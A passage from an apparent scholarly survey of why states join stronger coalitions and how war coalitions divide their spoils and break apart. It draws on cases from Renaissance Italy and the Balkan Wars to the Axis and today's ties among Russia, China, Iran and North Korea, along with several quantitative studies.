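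- the Trentino and the German-speaking South Tyrol, up to the Brenner Pass;
- Trieste, Istria and northern Dalmatia, on the Adriatic;
- the Albanian port of Valona and the Dodecanese islands, which Italy already occupied;
- a share of Ottoman territory if the Allies divided it, and some colonial compensation if Britain and France took German colonies.

In return, Italy had to enter the war within a month. Its prime minister, Antonio Salandra, and his foreign minister, Sidney Sonnino, thought time was running out. The Russians had captured the Austrian fortress of Przemyśl in March, and the Allies were about to land at Gallipoli. The two ministers asked Britain for a loan of only £50 million, which made sense only for a short war. Giovanni Giolitti, the most powerful man in parliament, thought Italy could get "a good deal" without fighting, and most deputies probably agreed with him.

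On 2 May, six days after the treaty, German and Austrian forces broke through the Russian lines at Gorlice and began to drive the Russians out of Poland. Italy went to war on 23 May anyway. Its army fought eleven battles along the Isonzo river in just over two years and advanced only a few miles. At Caporetto in October 1917 the Austrians and Germans took nearly 300,000 prisoners and pushed the front back almost to Venice. About 600,000 Italian soldiers died in the war.

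At the Paris peace conference in 1919, President Wilson refused to be bound by a secret treaty that the United States had not signed. Italy received the Trentino, South Tyrol, Trieste and Istria, but almost none of Dalmatia, no German colonies and no part of Turkey. Italy also demanded Fiume, a port the treaty had not promised it, and its prime minister walked out of the conference when Wilson refused.

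Italy achieved its main aims on land, and its old enemy Austria-Hungary disappeared, so Schweller exaggerates when he says that Italy got "a loser's share". But many Italians felt the same way. The poet Gabriele D'Annunzio called the outcome a "mutilated victory" and seized Fiume with a band of armed followers in September 1919. The fascists took up the grievance, and Mussolini later went to war for some of the same coasts.

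### Romania in 1916

Romania also had a secret alliance with Austria-Hungary, and its prime minister, Ion Brătianu, also stayed neutral and bargained. He mainly wanted Transylvania, a part of Hungary where most people were Romanian. Romania had recently gained from joining a war late, when it attacked an almost beaten Bulgaria in 1913.

In June 1916 the Russian general Aleksei Brusilov shattered the Austrian armies in Galicia. The French told the Romanian prime minister, Ion Brătianu, that he must join now or lose his chance, but he went on negotiating until 17 August. The Allies then promised Romania Transylvania, most of Bukovina and the whole of the Banat, a region on the Hungarian plain. France and Russia had privately agreed to honour these promises only as far as the eventual peace allowed.

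By the time Romania declared war on 27 August, Brusilov's offensive was losing momentum. German, Austrian, Bulgarian and Ottoman troops attacked from two sides and took Bucharest on 6 December. The Romanians held on in the northeast until the Russian army collapsed around them, then made a separate peace in May 1918. They gave up Dobruja and the mountain passes and leased their oilfields to Germany for ninety years. Estimates of the dead vary, but perhaps 300,000 soldiers were killed or died of disease, along with several hundred thousand civilians.

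On 10 November 1918, one day before the armistice with Germany, Romania declared war again, this time when the war really was all but over. In the settlement it received Transylvania, Bukovina and much of the Banat, and it kept Bessarabia, which had left Russia that spring. Romania roughly doubled in size. It owed these gains less to the promises of 1916 than to the collapse of both neighbouring empires, which let the Romanian army occupy most of what Brătianu wanted.

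### How the bargain changes as a war goes on

A big victory makes joining the victor look safer and less demanding. It also reduces what the victor will offer in return. Turkey could have asked for a great deal in 1943, but by February 1945 the Allies were offering only a seat at a conference.

Salandra and Brătianu thought they could get the large reward given to early joiners while doing as little fighting as late ones. The generous terms should have worried them, because the Allies promised so much out of a serious need for more armies, which meant they expected plenty of fighting. A large offer suggests that the coalition's leader expects heavy losses in the rest of the war, though not necessarily that the outcome is in doubt. In 1945 the Americans made large concessions to Stalin for help in finishing off Japan, which was already beaten.

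The news can also be out of date by the time a government acts on it. Brătianu signed a treaty more than two months after Brusilov's first victories, and by then the Germans had moved troops east and the Russians had worn themselves out.

Stalin avoided this trade-off by agreeing on his reward at Yalta, well before he entered the war against Japan. According to The National Archives' *Soviet Japan and the termination of the Second World War*, the Allies no longer needed Soviet cooperation by the time of Potsdam. They would hardly have offered the Yalta terms then, but Stalin already had them in writing. He only had to enter the war before it ended, and his troops could then take most of the promised territory. Italy also had a written promise, and its troops occupied northern Dalmatia in November 1918, but it gave up nearly all of that land in 1920 after Wilson opposed its claim.

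### When latecomers make a peace more stable

Turkey fits Schweller's view that piling on strengthens the existing order when the winners are defending it. Turkey sought no territory, and its seat at the United Nations did not come at another state's expense.

The other cases suggest that what a coalition offers its recruits also matters. Once the Allies had promised Austrian and Hungarian land to Italy and Romania, they could no longer simply restore the Europe of 1914. Italy still had unmet claims after the peace, so recruiting it added a dissatisfied state to the winning side.

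Hasegawa notes that the Soviet Union and the United States both kept to the limits set at Yalta in the end, despite their distrust. In that sense the bargain helped prevent a clash between the victors. A Soviet landing on Hokkaido might have divided Japan as Germany was. But the late Soviet entry did lead to the division of Korea, and CSIS's *The Legacy of the Soviet Offensives of August 1945* traces some of the region's present confrontations to Soviet gains that summer. Japan still claims the southernmost Kurils and has never signed a peace treaty with Russia.

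Romania was satisfied after 1919 and firmly defended the new borders, but several of its neighbours were dissatisfied. In the summer of 1940, with France defeated and no one left to protect the settlement, the Soviet Union took back Bessarabia and seized northern Bukovina. Hungary then recovered northern Transylvania, and Bulgaria recovered the land it had lost to Romania in 1913.

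## How revisionist coalitions divide gains and why they break up

States that unite to take something from a third party share a goal only until they have taken it. Each member needs the others' armies during the war, but afterwards those armies keep it from taking a larger share. *Coalition Dynamics* (Barrett, 1992), an American officer's survey of research on coalitions, quotes Henry Kissinger's similar point that once the enemy is so weak that each ally could achieve its aims alone, "a coalition is at the mercy of its most determined member."

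Governments may join a revisionist coalition even when they expect it to break up. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) model an authoritarian regime in which three people share the spoils of office according to their power. Two of them may combine to remove the third even though both foresee that they will then turn on each other. A government might likewise join because being left out now may be more dangerous than having a partner that could attack later.

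### The Balkan League

In early 1912 the Ottoman Empire still ruled a broad band of land from the Adriatic to the Black Sea. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece all wanted parts of it, including land in Macedonia. On 13 March 1912 Serbia and Bulgaria signed an alliance with a secret annex on who would get which territory. Bulgaria wanted an autonomous Macedonia, which it hoped to absorb later. If autonomy proved impossible, the two would divide the region.

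Serbia promised to claim nothing southeast of a line from the Bulgarian border near Kriva Palanka to Lake Ohrid. Serbia and Bulgaria agreed to let the Russian tsar decide the future of the contested zone between this line and the Šar Mountains, including Skopje. Bulgaria's treaty with Greece, signed in May, did not mention territory. Both countries wanted the port of Salonika, but according to Barrett, Greece had not said so when the coalition formed.

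Montenegro joined the other three and started the war on 8 October. Barrett puts the Bulgarian force at 180,000 soldiers, the Serbian at 80,000 and the Greek at 50,000, against 240,000 Ottoman troops. The Bulgarians faced the main Ottoman army in Thrace, on the road to Constantinople, and had few men to spare for Macedonia. The Serbs overran the contested zone and then much of the land they had promised to Bulgaria. Greek troops entered Salonika a day before a Bulgarian division.

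Serbia had also expected to gain northern Albania and a port on the Adriatic, and its troops reached the coast in November. Austria-Hungary and Italy did not want Serbia there. At a conference in London that December, the great powers agreed to create a separate Albania, and Serbia eventually had to withdraw. It then asked Bulgaria to revise the treaty and let it keep more of Macedonia.

The Serbs had a case for more land than their agreement with Bulgaria gave them, because there was now less territory to divide and Serbia had borne all of the loss. They also complained that Bulgaria had not sent the 100,000 men it had promised for the Macedonian front, while Serbia had sent troops to help besiege Adrianople, which the treaty did not require. The Bulgarians replied that they had done the hardest fighting and that Serbia had signed away the land in question.

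The Treaty of London of 30 May 1913 ceded nearly all Ottoman territory in Europe to the Balkan allies jointly and left them to divide it. Barrett is mistaken in writing that it awarded Macedonia to Serbia and Salonika to Greece. Two days later Serbia and Greece secretly allied against Bulgaria. Each held land that Bulgaria claimed, and neither had much reason to let the other face the Bulgarians alone.

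Tsar Nicholas II offered to arbitrate, as the 1912 treaty provided. Bulgaria wanted him to rule only on the contested zone, while Serbia wanted him to reconsider the whole division. Waiting favoured the Serbs and Greeks, who already occupied most of the disputed land. Bulgaria had kept its peasant army in the field since the autumn, and its generals warned that they must use it soon or send it home.

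On the night of 29 June 1913 the Bulgarian army attacked its Serbian and Greek allies. King Ferdinand and his commander, General Savov, apparently acted without the cabinet's approval, and they may have wanted only to seize some ground before the arbitration. The cabinet ordered a halt within days, but the Serbs and Greeks fought on. Romania, neutral in the first war, declared war on 10 July and marched toward Sofia almost unopposed, because the Bulgarian army was in the west. The Ottomans retook Adrianople.

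The Treaty of Bucharest, signed on 10 August, settled most of the new borders, and Bulgaria made a separate peace with the Ottomans in September.

| Territory | What the allies agreed in 1912 | Who held it at the end of 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| North and west of the Šar Mountains | Serbia | Serbia and Montenegro, apart from the new Albania |
| Contested zone around Skopje | The tsar would decide | Serbia |
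| Macedonia southeast of the line | Bulgaria, as far as Serbia was concerned | Serbia and Greece, with a smaller part for Bulgaria |
| Salonika | Nothing | Greece |
| East of the Struma river and the Rhodope Mountains | Bulgaria, as far as Serbia was concerned | Divided among Bulgaria, Greece and the Ottomans |

Serbia grew by more than four fifths and Greece by about two thirds. Bulgaria gained some land overall but lost southern Dobruja to Romania. In 1915 Bulgaria joined Germany and Austria-Hungary, largely to take Macedonia from Serbia, but it lost Macedonia again in 1918.

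The Balkan League collapsed so fast partly because its agreement had no rule for sharing an unexpected loss and promised Bulgaria land that Serbian troops would probably reach first. Bulgaria therefore depended on Serbia to hand over conquests voluntarily. The same difficulty makes followers doubt a leader's promises before victory. Ambition alone does not explain the collapse, because the members had been just as ambitious when they formed the League.

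### Naples and Venice

A coalition can break up even when it has only two members and a written agreement on how to divide the gains. In the Treaty of Granada of November 1500, Louis XII of France and Ferdinand of Aragon agreed to take the kingdom of Naples from its king, a relative of Ferdinand. Louis would get the city of Naples and the north, and Ferdinand would get Apulia and Calabria in the south.

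France and Spain conquered the kingdom of Naples in 1501 and were fighting each other by the following summer. Their partition treaty had not clearly assigned some of the districts between their shares. One of these, the Capitanata, was very valuable because the crown taxed the huge flocks of sheep that wintered there. Ferdinand's army drove the French out by the beginning of 1504, and Spain kept all of Naples. Schweller traces nearly sixty years of intermittent Franco-Spanish war in Italy to this quarrel.

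In December 1508 Louis XII and the emperor Maximilian formed the League of Cambrai against Venice, and Ferdinand and Pope Julius II joined them. Each claimed Venetian land next to his own. Louis wanted to enlarge Milan, Ferdinand wanted ports in Apulia, Maximilian claimed cities in the northeast, and the Pope wanted the towns of the Romagna, such as Ravenna and Rimini. These claims overlapped much less than the claims in Macedonia did.

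The French destroyed a Venetian army at Agnadello in May 1509, and the Pope soon had the towns he claimed. He then worried more about France, now the strongest power in northern Italy, than about a beaten Venice. In February 1510 he made peace with the Venetians. The next year he formed a Holy League with Venice and Spain to expel the French.

The Pope's change of sides shows why it is hard to hold a coalition together with spoils. A successful war can turn a revisionist state into a status quo one, because a follower that has taken the land it wanted has less to gain from further war and more to protect. Giving a follower everything it was promised may therefore end its usefulness, so the leader has a reason to hand over the spoils slowly.

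### Rules for dividing the spoils

One way to divide conquered land is by relative power. Schweller quotes the historian Garrett Mattingly, who said of the Italian partitions that "the biggest dog gets the meatiest bone" and the others help themselves in order of size. Schweller thinks this practice contradicts the view, associated with Joseph Grieco, that states refuse deals in which their partners gain more. Whether it does depends on whether states compare the gap in their power or the ratio. Suppose two allies have strengths of 60 and 30 and divide a gain of 30 in proportion. They end up with 80 and 40, so the gap has grown but the larger ally is still twice as strong. An equal division would leave them at 75 and 45, and the larger ally might reasonably object that it had lost relative power.

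Allies can also divide the spoils by treaty before they fight. This lets each one decide whether the war is worth joining, but they have to guess what territory they will conquer and whose troops will occupy it. Leaving the terms vague avoids an early quarrel. Barrett cites a study of 130 alliances between 1815 and 1939 in which those with ambiguous goals lasted slightly longer than those with clear ones. Greece and Bulgaria might never have allied if they had first had to settle who would get Salonika, but because they left the question open, they still had to resolve it when both had armies in the city.

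The political scientist Harvey Starr studied what allies actually received in *War Coalitions* (1972). His data, as Barrett reports them, cover 36 war coalitions between 1821 and 1967, with 122 participants. Starr compared three rules:

- Under the contribution rule, members that do more to win get more.
- Under the losses rule, members that suffer more get more. The Soviet Union argued this way for its dominance of Eastern Europe after 1945.
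- Under the community rule, members that are friendly and ideologically close share more equally.

Starr found that contribution was the strongest and most common basis for division. That result is hard to separate from division by power, because strong states usually contribute the most. Losses are also hard to separate from power. The Soviet army had suffered enormously, but it was also occupying most of the countries in question. Cases where power and contribution diverge, such as Stalin's large rewards in 1945 for a very short war against Japan, would be more informative.

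Contributions are also hard to measure, and each Balkan ally could pick the measure that favoured it. By Barrett's figures, Bulgaria supplied 58% of the soldiers from the three main allies, Serbia 26% and Greece 16%. He also cites social psychology research that found that a coalition's large members usually get about halfway between a proportional share and an equal one, which for Bulgaria would be 46%. But counting soldiers leaves out the Greek navy, which kept the Ottomans from bringing reinforcements across the Aegean.

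Barrett, following Starr, adds that a reward has to match what a member wants. He says that Bulgaria received the largest area after the First Balkan War, roughly in line with its contribution. But the land was in Thrace, and Bulgaria had gone to war mainly for Macedonia, which no amount of land in Thrace could replace.

William Riker proposed that coalitions grow only until they are large enough to win, because every extra member takes a share. The war coalitions Starr studied were usually larger. Governments can't confidently calculate the smallest winning force, and they may want a quick victory or admit a state just to keep it from joining the enemy. Starr's finding covers war coalitions in general, so it doesn't test Schweller's narrower prediction that revisionists prefer small coalitions.

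### How often wartime partners become enemies

Starr's *Coalitions and Future War* (1975) followed the same coalitions into later wars. It looked at 624 pairs of states that had fought on the same side and asked whether they were allies or enemies in another war afterward. Only 13.5% became enemies. Barrett's figure of 28% is the share among pairs in which both states took part in a later war, which were roughly half of the total.

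Starr counted 84 pairs of major powers, and 36% of them became enemies, compared with about 10% of all other pairs. Major-power status and a shared border were among the factors that best distinguished future enemies from future allies. Starr remarked gloomily that officials can't do much about either.

These figures suggest that Bulgaria's break with its allies was unusual, at least among smaller states, but counting pairs gives big coalitions a lot of weight. A coalition of four states contains six pairs, while one of twenty contains 190, so many of the pairs must come from a few very large coalitions, in which most members had no claims on each other's land. Starr's overall rate is a poor guide to what happens when three neighbours conquer a province they all want.

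### When allies distrust each other

The danger of fighting each other later may affect how hard allies fight now. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler 2019) models two allies facing one opponent. Each of the three decides how much of its resources to turn into arms. The rest is wealth, which the winners can seize. If the alliance wins, each ally keeps its own wealth and takes a share of the opponent's in proportion to the arms it contributed.

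There is a probability *v* that the alliance collapses and all three fight for themselves. An ally's expected payoff is

(1 − *v*) × (payoff if the alliance holds) + *v* × (payoff in a three-way fight)

Arms now help against the opponent and also protect against the partner. Allies that distrust each other therefore arm more, and fewer of them free-ride on the other. The table gives the results when the two allies and their opponent each start with a third of the total resources. The last two columns follow from the model's equations.

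| Chance of collapse (*v*) | Share of all resources that the allies spend on arms | Chance of winning if the alliance holds | Chance that it holds and wins | Each ally's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 44% | 44% | 0.123 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% | 38% | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 56% | 28% | 0.123 |
| 0.75 | 37% | 61% | 15% | 0.119 |

Niou and Zeigler conclude that rivalry makes an alliance more likely to win and can leave its members better off. But rivalry improves the odds only if the alliance survives, and the chance that it both survives and wins falls steadily as rivalry grows. Each ally's benefit is also small, at most a little over 1% in this example.

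When allies are unequal, the weaker one tends to bear more of the burden of arming as distrust grows. In one example, the stronger ally begins with 46% of all resources and the weaker with 29%. If the chance of collapse is one half, the stronger spends 35% of its resources on arms and the weaker spends 45%. A small state that follows a leader it doesn't trust may spend a large share of its resources protecting itself from that leader.

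Niou and Zeigler advise states to bandwagon with friends and balance with enemies. Their second example of a small state's choice supports the advice about enemies. In it, a state with 30% of the resources prefers an equally weak partner to one with 40%, even if the weak partner is twice as likely to break with it. The advice about friends has weaker support. They say the small state should follow the strong one if that alliance has a 5% chance of collapse and the alternative has a 95% chance, but under their payoff formula, balancing is slightly better (0.113 versus 0.111). With these strengths, following is better only if the strong partner is almost perfectly reliable and the weak one is almost certain to break the alliance.

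In an experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), players who had beaten a common opponent could share the prize peacefully or fight over it. They fought more often when the peaceful split would have been unequal or when they had contributed unequally to the victory. Promises not to attack each other made no difference. When players expected a fight over the prize, their alliance did worse against the outside enemy.

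The two results may differ because of what survives the first fight. In Niou and Zeigler's model, a state can also use its arms to defend itself against its ally. If winning uses up the effort, as a contest usually uses up the money spent on it, the prospect of another fight only makes victory worth less. Real wars fall between these two cases. Bulgaria still had a large army in June 1913, but it had lost many of its best soldiers in Thrace.

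### The Axis

Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact in September 1940. They never fought one another over spoils while all three were expanding, partly because they mostly wanted different places. The pact recognised German and Italian leadership in Europe and Japanese leadership in East Asia.

Germany, Italy and Japan coordinated very little. Mussolini invaded Greece in October 1940 without giving Hitler a chance to object. Germany had told Japan little of its plans when Japan signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union in April 1941, two months before the German invasion. Japan did not tell Germany when it would attack Pearl Harbor. Japan stayed neutral toward the Soviet Union until 1945, and for most of that time Soviet ships carried American supplies across the Pacific to Vladivostok. Britain and the United States, by contrast, set up a joint military staff within weeks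 of Pearl Harbor.

Germany's partnership with Stalin broke down partly over territory that both wanted to control. In Berlin in November 1940, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, pressed for a free hand in Finland, influence in Bulgaria and bases near the Turkish straits. Hitler had already been considering an invasion of the Soviet Union since the summer, and he gave the formal order a month after the talks.

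Hitler had more success managing two weaker followers, Hungary and Romania. Their direct talks over Transylvania failed in August 1940, and a war between them would have endangered the Romanian oilfields, which Germany needed. So on 30 August, in Vienna, the German and Italian foreign ministers imposed a division. The Second Vienna Award gave Hungary northern Transylvania, about 43,000 square kilometres with some 2.5 million people. The Romanian foreign minister fainted when he saw the map. Germany and Italy guaranteed what was left of Romania.

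Neither Hungary nor Romania was satisfied with the Second Vienna Award of 1940, which divided Transylvania between them. Hungary feared Hitler might reverse the award and Romania hoped he would, so both tried to please him, which turned out to suit him. They joined the Tripartite Pact within three days of each other in November 1940 and later sent armies to fight in the Soviet Union. On the Don in 1942, an Italian army stood between the Hungarians and the Romanians, partly to keep them from fighting each other.

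Tsar Nicholas failed to impose a settlement on Serbia and Bulgaria in 1913 because neither depended on him as heavily as Hungary and Romania later depended on Hitler. But Hitler's settlement lasted only while he had the power to enforce it. When Romania changed sides in August 1944, its army joined the Soviets in driving the Germans and Hungarians out of northern Transylvania.

### Whether a divided coalition is less dangerous

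Thomas Christensen argues in *Worse than a Monolith* (2011) that a poorly coordinated revisionist alliance can be harder to deter and negotiate with than a united one. His evidence comes from communist alliances in Asia during the Cold War.

In 1950 Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South, but he and Mao had not worked out what China would do if the Americans intervened. China had no troops in North Korea when American forces prepared to cross into it, and Chinese warnings did not persuade Washington. In Christensen's account, a better coordinated alliance could have signalled its intentions earlier and more clearly, which might have kept the war from growing.

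At the Geneva conference of 1954, the Soviets and Chinese were working closely together and pressed the Vietnamese communists to accept a divided country. But by the mid-1960s Moscow and Beijing were competing to lead the communist movement. Neither wanted to look less committed than the other, so both armed North Vietnam, and China discouraged it from negotiating. The Sino-Soviet split eventually helped the United States, but at first it made the war in Vietnam harder for the United States to end.

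The start of the First Balkan War fits part of this argument. On 8 October 1912 Austria-Hungary and Russia, speaking for the great powers, warned the Balkan states that the powers would accept no territorial changes. Montenegro declared war the same day. A warning to a coalition may fail if the most reckless member can start the fighting and bring in the rest.

Christensen's argument applies best when rivals compete to help a common client, as Moscow and Beijing could both gain standing by arming Hanoi. Serbia and Bulgaria, by contrast, wanted the same towns, and their rivalry soon allowed the Ottomans to recover Adrianople. A lack of coordination can also make a coalition hard to deter but weak in a long war, as happened to the Axis.

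### Russia, China, Iran and North Korea

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, scholars have debated whether China, Russia, Iran and North Korea form a coalition. In *The Axis of Upheaval* (2024), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Richard Fontaine say that shared opposition to the American-led order is drawing the four together and that each makes the others more capable. Christopher Chivvis and Jack Keating of the Carnegie Endowment, also writing in 2024, put more weight on the fact that most of the cooperation is between pairs of countries and that the war in Ukraine has driven much of it.

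Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have given one another substantial but uneven help. Iran supplied Russia with attack drones and the means to make them. North Korea sent shells and missiles and, in late 2024, more than 10,000 soldiers to fight in Russia's Kursk region, a few months after the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty. China has bought Russian oil and sold Russia electronics and machine tools with military uses. Russia's treaty with Iran, signed in January 2025, does not commit either country to defend the other. When Israel and then the United States bombed Iran that June, neither Russia nor China fought on Iran's side.

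Russia's main territorial aim is in Ukraine and China's is in Taiwan, so they don't have to divide a shared conquest the way the Balkan League had to divide Macedonia. This removes one common reason coalitions break up, but it also gives each partner less reason to fight for the others, as with Germany and Japan. North Korea's help to Russia is easier to explain as bandwagoning for profit, because Russia can pay in money, food, oil and military technology without first winning the war.

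Russia and Iran compete to sell discounted oil to Chinese refiners, and North Korea's ties with Russia make it less dependent on China. Christensen's account of the 1960s suggests that the rivalry between Russia and China over North Korea deserves the most attention. If Moscow and Beijing compete for influence in Pyongyang, each will find it harder to restrain North Korea in a crisis.

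## Comparative studies of when weak states join the stronger side

Most followers are much weaker than the state they follow, and Walt puts weakness first among the conditions that make bandwagoning more likely. But weakness may affect bandwagoning out of fear differently from bandwagoning for profit. A weak state has trouble resisting a threat, so it has more reason to give in. It also adds little to a coalition, so a leader has less reason to reward it for joining. Weak states might therefore join the stronger side more often than strong states do, but still rarely for profit.

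Miriam Fendius Elman (1995), in *The Foreign Policies of Small States*, defines a small state, whatever its size, as one that can neither threaten a great power nor defend itself against an equally determined one. She studied three wars that the United States fought while it was still weak, from the naval Quasi-War with France in 1798 to the Mexican-American War, and found that the rules of presidential government explained American strategy better than outside pressure did. This contradicts what she says most scholars assume, that small states are too exposed to let domestic politics influence their foreign policy. Unlike most small states, however, the United States had an ocean between itself and the European powers.

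### Small states under threat

Eric Labs concluded in his 1992 article "Do Weak States Bandwagon?" that bandwagoning is small states' last choice. If he is right, we should see small states resist even when nobody will help them.

Schweller objects that Labs defined bandwagoning as giving in to threats, so his article actually ranks capitulation last. Labs's conclusion may well be correct for frightened states, but he left out states seeking spoils.

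Weak states can often join the stronger side even when it is their last choice, because the other choices are unavailable. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and a base and some border territory from Finland. None of the four had an ally that could reach it in time. The three Baltic governments accepted the demands within two weeks of one another, and the Soviets occupied their countries in June 1940. Finland refused, fought alone for three and a half months, and lost about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence.

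Gain played a small part even in these cases. Lithuania's treaty with the Soviet Union gave it the city of Vilnius, which it had claimed for almost twenty years and which the Soviets had just taken from Poland. Lithuania seems unlikely to have admitted Soviet troops for Vilnius alone. Finland had resisted the Soviet Union most stubbornly, but less than two years later it followed an expanding power too, joining the German attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 partly to recover what it had lost.

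Even scholars who think bandwagoning is rare sometimes expect it from weak states. Stephen Van Evera called it a "rare event", but he supported sending American forces to the Persian Gulf in 1990. As Schweller points out, Van Evera argued that Syria, Jordan, Yemen and Lebanon might also succumb to Iraq if it went on to take the other Gulf states. These positions are compatible if weak states usually resist but give in when left alone beside a much stronger neighbour.

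### Threats to the ruler

Deborah Larson objects to Walt's theory mainly because states in similar positions often do opposite things, with some strong states bandwagoning and some weak ones balancing. She therefore measures a state's strength partly by how well established its institutions are and whether its people accept their rulers as legitimate.

Larson assumes that rulers care most about staying in power. Joining a strong state can help an insecure government survive because the strong state may stop supporting rebels, its money can buy off discontent, and a powerful ally discourages domestic rivals. Larson adds that the ruler gains "an aura of invincibility" from the patron's victories.

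The events of 1939 fit her argument fairly well. The presidents of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all ruled without free elections, while Finland was a democracy whose parties united behind the war. But Finland also had a larger population than any of the other three and terrain that was much easier to defend, so this one comparison can't separate the effects of legitimacy from those of geography.

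Steven David (1991), in *Explaining Third World Alignment*, argues that leaders in poorer countries have to counter domestic and foreign threats at the same time, which he calls "omnibalancing". He counts at least 183 successful coups and 174 failed attempts in the Third World between 1945 and mid-1985. Foreign governments played a significant part in supporting or suppressing only slightly more than a tenth of them. A leader in this position may reasonably worry more about a coup by the army than about a foreign attack.

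Omnibalancing can lead a ruler to join a hostile power, giving in to a secondary threat in order to resist the main one. For example, if a superpower arms a neighbour or a rebel movement that might overthrow the government, the ruler may be able to cut off this more immediate enemy's support by aligning with the superpower.

Ethiopia is one of David's main cases. In 1977 its military ruler, Mengistu Haile Mariam, was fighting separatists in Eritrea when Somalia, which the Soviet Union had armed, invaded from the southeast. Mengistu abandoned the United States, which had been Ethiopia's chief arms supplier for decades, and aligned with the Soviets. They sent huge quantities of weapons, and Cuban troops helped him drive out the Somalis. David notes that analysts of very different political views agree that Mengistu was trying to survive rather than acting out of ideology.

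His other main case is Egypt, which Anwar Sadat moved in the opposite direction during the 1970s, from the Soviet Union to the United States. The United States could offer money for Egypt's troubled economy and press Israel to return the Sinai peninsula. Sadat and Mengistu can't both have been joining the superpower that seemed to be winning. Each chose the patron that could provide what he needed, which is closer to Schweller's view than to Waltz's. But both largely wanted protection, and accepting arms to avoid being overthrown is not much like going to war to gain territory.

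David does not count either case as bandwagoning, because neither ruler appeased his principal enemy. His classification shows how flexible omnibalancing can be. Almost any alliance protects a ruler against somebody, so the theory can predict alignments only if we identify the main threat before the ruler chooses a side.

Jack Levy and Michael Barnett argue that Third World leaders form alliances to obtain money and arms, which they use to pursue domestic goals and strengthen their hold on power as well as to meet threats. Foreign arms also let a ruler avoid imposing unpopular taxes to pay for an army.

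According to Schweller, Walt could answer most of these critics. Walt and Waltz both treat political stability as part of a state's power, so a country with an illegitimate government counts as weak, and they would expect it to bandwagon. A ruler who joins one enemy to resist a worse one is still responding to the greatest danger. These replies defend Walt's theory but make it harder to test. If "weak" can mean either a small army or a hated government, we need to know which leads states to join the stronger side.

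### Counting alliances with a threatening power

Maroš Lauer's *Aliančné správanie štátov v teórii rovnováhy moci* (2017), a Slovak study of alliances and the balance of power, classifies what 27 European and 10 South American states did in each year between 1816 and 1939. It measures material strength separately from type of government. Lauer leaves out Britain and Brazil, the strongest states in their regions, because they had no stronger power to join.

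For each of the others, he identifies the main threat by adding each other country's scores for power and closeness. He counts a state as bandwagoning if its firmest alliance is with this threat, and as balancing if it is with another country. He found 896 state-years of balancing and only 68 of bandwagoning. Nearly two thirds of all state-years count as neither.

The table shows how four conditions affected these choices when Lauer considered them together. It reports an effect only if a result that strong had less than a 5% chance of arising by accident.

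| Condition | Balancing in Europe | Balancing in South America | Bandwagoning in Europe | Bandwagoning in South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state is weaker | Less | No clear effect | No clear effect | More |
| Its main threat is closer | More | Less | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| It has more potential allies nearby | More | Less | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| It is more democratic | Less | Less | No clear effect | No clear effect |

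In Europe, halving a state's power cut its odds of balancing to about a fifth, but it did not clearly make the state more likely to bandwagon. The weak states that gave up on balancing seem mostly to have stayed out of alliances or kept equal ties with both sides. This looks more like the hiding Schroeder describes than bandwagoning.

The South American result is stronger but less trustworthy. In Lauer's simplest model, halving a state's power multiplies its odds of bandwagoning by about 23, and by more than 1,000 after he adds the other conditions. An estimate this large and unstable probably depends on a handful of alliances, each counted once for every year it lasted.

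Lauer's rules also tend to classify alliances as balancing, because any alliance with a country other than the main threat counts. Serbia's 1912 treaty with Bulgaria would almost certainly qualify, since Bulgaria was too weak to be the greatest danger to Serbia. Yet the two allied to take land from the Ottomans, not to protect themselves from a stronger neighbour. Lauer recognises that a small state may sign a treaty with the strongest power in the hope of profit, but his data record only which states signed treaties with each other, not their reasons for signing.

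Brittnee Carter (2015), in *If You See a Bandwagon, Is It Really Too Late?*, also tested the role of domestic strife. She defined bandwagoning as allying with an aggressor. Of 83,107 observations of pairs of states, only 31, from 1936 to 1999, met this definition. Bandwagoning was more common between neighbours and when the aggressor had been more hostile in military disputes.

Two of Carter's results fit poorly with the usual view of weak states. Bandwagoning was more likely when the two countries were close to equal in power, and internal trouble made no clear difference. The second result doesn't refute Larson or David, because with so few cases the true effect could be large in either direction. Her measure of internal trouble was also poor, because it included involvement in a military dispute with another country. Some of her pairs, such as Indonesia and Australia, hardly look like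 a weak state joining an aggressor.

In *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, Carter (2022) found that weak states ally with aggressive neighbours when they face an external threat, especially if they also suffer political strife at home. Her finding supports Larson and David, though she used statistical comparison and they did not. She advises states that want to preserve the existing order to find unstable countries early and help them build working governments.

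Her finding implies different motives depending on whether the external threat comes from the aggressor or a third country, but neither motive is mainly a desire for spoils. A state that joins an aggressor because it fears that aggressor is close to capitulating. If the threat comes from a third country, the state may be looking for a protector, as Bavaria was when it joined Napoleon against Austria.

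### The neighbours of China and Russia

Motin finds that very few states have sided with China or Russia since 2008. He studies seven that did: Armenia, Belarus and Serbia in Europe, and Cambodia, Myanmar, North Korea and Pakistan in Asia. He concludes that states bandwagoned only when they were in conflict with a third country and received little help from the United States. Pakistan, for example, has a strong reason to value Chinese weapons because of its long conflict with India.

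He distinguishes three degrees of bandwagoning. In full alignment, a state commits itself to the stronger power. In survival accommodation, it makes concessions for safety, and in profit accommodation, it makes them for gain. A state's choice depends on how badly China or Russia could hurt it, how serious its other conflict is, and how much help it gets from the United States.

Profit accommodation differs from bandwagoning for profit, despite the similar name. Motin's theory begins with minor powers facing a threatening great power, while Schweller was most interested in states that face no such threat. A distant country that supports China in return for loans might therefore be a better example of bandwagoning for profit than any of China's neighbours, but it would fall outside Motin's study.

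Alexandre Haym's review for E-International Relations praises Motin for admitting where his cases don't fit the theory, above all North Korea. Haym thinks this exception needed more explanation. He would have started the North Korean case in the mid-1990s, when an agreement with the United States over its nuclear programme also changed its relations with China. He also wanted more about nuclear deterrence, since nuclear weapons may let a small state resist a neighbour that could otherwise overwhelm it. Christophe Kerdodé, reviewing *Bandwagoning in International Relations* in 2026, expects specialists on these countries to be unmoved by its generalisations.

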